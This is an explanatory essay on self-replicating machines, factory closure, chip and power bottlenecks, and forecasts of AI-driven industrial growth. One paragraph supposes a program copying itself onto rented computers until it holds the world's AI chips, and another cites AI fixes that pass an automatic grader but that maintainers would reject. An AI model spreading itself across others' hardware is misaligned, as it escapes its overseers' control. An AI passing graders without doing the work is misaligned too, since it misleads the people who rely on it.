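The physical counterpart of a seed AI is a machine that can make more machines like itself. John von Neumann worked out the logic of one in the 1940s. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes his machine as surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. The machine follows instructions on a memory tape to pick up a part, check whether it is the right one, throw it back if not, and join the right parts together. Once it has built a second machine, it copies its tape into that machine and switches it on.

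Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine uses its tape in two ways. It follows the tape to build the new machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it. The tape therefore doesn't have to describe itself. This answers an old objection that a self-reproducing machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

However, the machine doesn't make its own parts, which are already fairly complicated. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. This is easy because somebody else has done nearly all the work. Engineers therefore ask about a system's closure, the share of its own parts and materials that it can make for itself, which is almost zero for the fuse robot.

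The NASA team wanted a factory with far more closure. Rockets would land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, where robots would dig up soil, extract useful elements, make parts and assemble new machines under a roof of solar cells. In a paper on the same design, Freitas and Zachary (1981) estimated that the seed would need about 1.7 megawatts of power and could make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy. They called their figures crude. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* describes a later version that would start at 10 tonnes and grow to 100 before copying itself.

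If the NASA seed took a year to set up and the number of factories then doubled annually, there would be 512 after ten years, producing a total of about 51,000 tons a year. Freitas and Zachary give a figure of about a million tons a year. They assume that all the existing factories work together on each new one, so that it starts contributing sooner. In the best case, the number of factories would grow about 2.7-fold a year.

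The Moon's soil contains all the elements the factory needs, but some are very rare. A factory built from 18 fairly common elements would have to process 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of new machinery. One that used the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would have to process almost 3,000 kilograms. Both could get more than 90 per cent of their materials from no more than 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to make 90 to 95 per cent of the factory on the Moon and import the rest, which they called "vitamins", from Earth.

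The factory must also make the tools that make its parts, and those tools have parts of their own. Freitas and Zachary point out that if each part requires, on average, at least one new kind of part, the list of parts never ends. If the average is below one, the list is finite. Yudkowsky used the same series for intelligence, but here a low number is good. A design that starts with 100 kinds of part, each requiring an average of 0.9 new kinds, ends up with 1,000. If the average is 0.99, it ends up with 10,000.

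The world's industry as a whole can make all the machines it uses, so a complete list of the machines needed is finite. Freitas and Zachary wrote that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be, which is Sandberg's question about the minimal group applied to machines.

### The last few per cent

Importing 5 per cent of a factory sounds like a minor dependence, but it eventually determines how fast the factory can grow:

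most new machinery per year = imports per year ÷ imported share

Suppose a 100-ton factory doubles every year, and its suppliers on Earth can send at most 1,000 tons of parts a year. The table shows how long the doubling can continue if the factory cannot stockpile parts.

| Share the factory makes itself | Most it can add in a year | Years of doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 tons | 7 |
| 95% | 20,000 tons | 8 |
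| 99% | 100,000 tons | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 tons | 14 |

If the factory makes 95 per cent of its own machinery, it weighs 25,600 tons after eight years. It can then add only 20,000 tons a year, so its growth falls to 78 per cent in the ninth year and 44 per cent in the tenth, and keeps falling. Raising the share to 99.9 per cent cuts the imports needed per ton of machinery to a fiftieth, but allows only six more years of doubling. If the suppliers expand by 3 per cent a year, the factory's growth will eventually fall to about 3 per cent too, however small the imported share.

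The factory can escape this limit by making the missing parts itself or switching to a design that doesn't need them. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls nearly complete closure of matter, energy and information the most critical requirement for self-replication. The factory might also help its suppliers grow faster. A lunar factory could do little to help a chip plant on Earth, but an AI company can pay its suppliers to expand and help them design better equipment. Its growth then depends on how quickly the suppliers can use the money and the designs.

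### Chips and electricity

An AI data centre produces software but none of its own hardware, so its closure for materials is close to zero. The chips depend on an especially long chain of firms. Nvidia designs processors with software from other specialist companies, and TSMC manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Most of the fast memory comes from South Korea, and Japanese firms supply much of the silicon and many of the chemicals. Turning a silicon wafer into finished chips takes about three months, and building a new factory takes years.

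The largest AI data centres in 2026 each use around a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces and roughly 600 times what the lunar seed would have needed. If solar panels average 45 watts per square metre over day and night, supplying a gigawatt takes about 22 square kilometres of them, plus batteries.

The chips in an AI data centre weigh very little. If each processor accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a gigawatt data centre has about 700,000 processors. At roughly 1.5 grams of silicon each, they contain about a tonne in total. A robot factory that could make everything in the data centre except the processors would have almost perfect closure by weight and still be unable to make a single working AI computer. Freitas and Zachary listed microelectronics first among the imports because the parts were light and hard to make, which was sensible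 for a project concerned with the cost of rockets. For a self-improving AI, how hard a part is to make matters more than its weight.

With a steady supply of power, a roomful of AI equipment could run for years without new chips, because chips last that long. This makes it look self-sufficient, but without new equipment it could not grow or replace itself. If the electricity failed, it would stop as soon as its batteries and generators ran out.

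A program that copies itself onto rented computers is much like the fuse robot. It can copy itself quickly because other people have already built the computers. If it started on 1 per cent of the world's AI chips, it could double its share fewer than seven times before it had them all. More efficient software would let it fit more copies on the same chips for a while, but once those improvements ran out, it would need new chips and could grow only as fast as the chip industry made them.

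### Practice as an import

AI companies may also depend on the outside world for experience. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that most jobs leave no record for them to practise on. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself, while the text available for most other jobs only describes the work. Reed compares learning from such descriptions to training a chess program on commentary instead of games, and adds that learning more efficiently from data does not help when the data do not exist.

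He also doubts that an AI could fill this gap with simulations. Without contact with real work, it cannot tell whether it's getting better at the work or only at its own tests. Reed points out that even in programming, where testing is easiest, software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the AI-written fixes that an automatic grader accepted. Some of the necessary information also doesn't exist until people act. Companies, for example, find out what customers will buy by trying to sell it to them. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. He expects an isolated data centre to improve on its own tests and so only appear to approach superintelligence.

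This is a good argument against relying on a data centre cut off from the economy, but leading AI companies already have many customers and can learn from some of their work. An AI might also learn a new job quickly after starting it, as people do. Reed considers this reply but doubts that automated researchers could develop such an ability without a realistic range of problems to test it on. They could at least test it on games, programming languages and scientific data that the AI had never seen. Success there would be some evidence that the AI could learn other jobs, though weaker evidence for sales or surgery than for office work.

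If an AI could learn on the job, it might not need to be deployed for long. A thousand copies working in a thousand companies and sharing what they learned would gain about 19 years of experience a week. They would still have to wait for employers to start using them, and for slow results, such as whether a new product sells. Institutions and the pace of events would cause these delays, which are the kind More expected.

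### How fast robots and factories could multiply

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) divides the usual forecast of rapid change into two claims. The first, which the essay considers quite plausible, is that automated research would quickly make AI far better than human experts. The second is that such AIs would then develop technologies like molecular manufacturing within a couple of years. Almost nobody has tried to check the second claim, according to the essay. The essay proposes that researchers pick one technology, specify how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimate how long the work would take.

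Engineers have sometimes worked out what was possible well in advance. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel. Epoch AI cites this among its examples but admits that it chose them because they succeeded. Tsiolkovsky's example shows why such calculations are a poor guide to how quickly a technology can be built, since no rocket reached space for another 41 years. Estimating how quickly AI could build one would require knowing how many of those years were spent on thinking and how many on building and testing.

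Robots would be an AI's most useful equipment for building things. *AI Frontiers' AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. This seems right for robots that a person could control well remotely, though Reed would expect the AI to need practice. Making enough robots would still be a problem.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The parts most likely to run short are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing production of these would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used them. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, although American companies could convert a car plant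 in six to ten months.

Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, if demand for robots suddenly soared at the end of 2027. They assume that ordinary people manage the work and leave out robots that build other robots.

Ten million robots would equal only about 0.3 per cent of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. If factories made 10 million in the first year and doubled their output every year after that, robots would outnumber human workers in the ninth year. That would be an enormous change, but still a soft takeoff on Vinge's scale.

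Researchers at Forethought have estimated how much faster production could grow once robots do the building. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describe an "industrial explosion" in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories build more of themselves without people, and finally atomically precise manufacturing takes over. They discuss a case for output doubling every week. Hadshar and Davidson (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, estimate that robots and factories could double about once a year with existing physical technology, and much faster later.

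Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* presents a separate estimate by the physicist Damon Binder, who also arrives at a doubling time of roughly a year if labour were free, even with heavy regulation. He uses input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from the others. A simpler calculation suggests why a year is plausible. If it takes $3 of buildings and machines to produce $1 of output a year, an economy that reinvested all its output would grow by 33 per cent a year and double in about two years, ignoring wear. If robots working day and night doubled the output of the same machines, the economy would double in about one year.

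According to Epoch AI, Binder has also designed a minimal solar power system that robots could double in weeks. The two results are compatible because a solar power system is one product, chosen for simplicity, while a whole economy also has to make mines, ships and chip factories. If solar panels doubled every month but the chips that control the robots doubled every year, there would soon be plenty of electricity but too few chips.

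Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason might be that a second robot factory doubles output without any new ideas, while software on fixed hardware improves only through discoveries, which may become harder to make. Factories can therefore grow exponentially without any improvement in technology, as long as they have enough land, energy and materials.

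Estimates of doubling times much shorter than a year rely partly on biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that some physical things can multiply that fast. A reader of *The industrial explosion* asked why anyone should treat the speed of living things as a limit, since evolution has not necessarily found the fastest design. But the comparison with fruit flies can be misleading, because they eat fruit and yeast, which supply complicated molecules ready-made, like von Neumann's sea of parts. Algae are a better comparison because they live on light, water and simple chemicals, and some of them can double within a day. They prove that fast growth with very high closure is possible, but no engineer knows how to build a robot factory that works the same way.

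Another objection, from David Manheim, is that the estimate for the phase in which AI directs human workers relied too heavily on a bell curve for worker quality. If the best workers are many times better than the average, AI that taught everyone to work like them could increase output by more than Hadshar and Davidson expected. This phase would also need the least new equipment, since the workers, tools and factories already exist.

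### Slow to start or slow to spread

Most of these obstacles would slow the effects of a takeoff more than its start. AI research needs chips, electricity and computer experiments, but not humanoid robots, drug trials or mining permits. Reed's argument also applies least to programming, which makes up much of AI research. A company could therefore automate its research while most other businesses were still deciding how to use the previous version of its software.

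The effects would reach different kinds of work at very different speeds. Work that needs only computers and a network connection, such as software, mathematics or engineering design, could begin to change immediately. Within weeks, workers who follow an AI's instructions on a phone could change how they build or repair things. Converting a factory would take months, and building one could take years. Testing whether a treatment adds ten years to people's lives might take most of a decade, whoever designed it.

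Governments could shorten some of these delays. Much of the difference between building a factory in eight months and building one in two years comes from how and where people build it, not from physical limits. Binder argues that competition would make it hard for countries to choose slow growth. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state might lose the race to develop advanced AI but win the race to industrialise with it. The slow institutions More describes would then hold back some countries much more than others, and the fastest country would matter most.

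Bostrom thought there might be a Singularity even without molecular manufacturing, especially if people count thoughts and experiences among the important features of the world. On that view, a data centre full of new minds would be a radical change even if the world outside looked the same. If people judge by goods, health or military power instead, the change would come later.

A takeoff needs chips and electricity both to begin and to affect the physical economy. Economic models of automated research show that fixed computing power limits research, and robots also need chips to control them. A takeoff might therefore begin quickly on existing hardware, use up the easiest software improvements within a year, and then have to wait two more years for the next chip factory.
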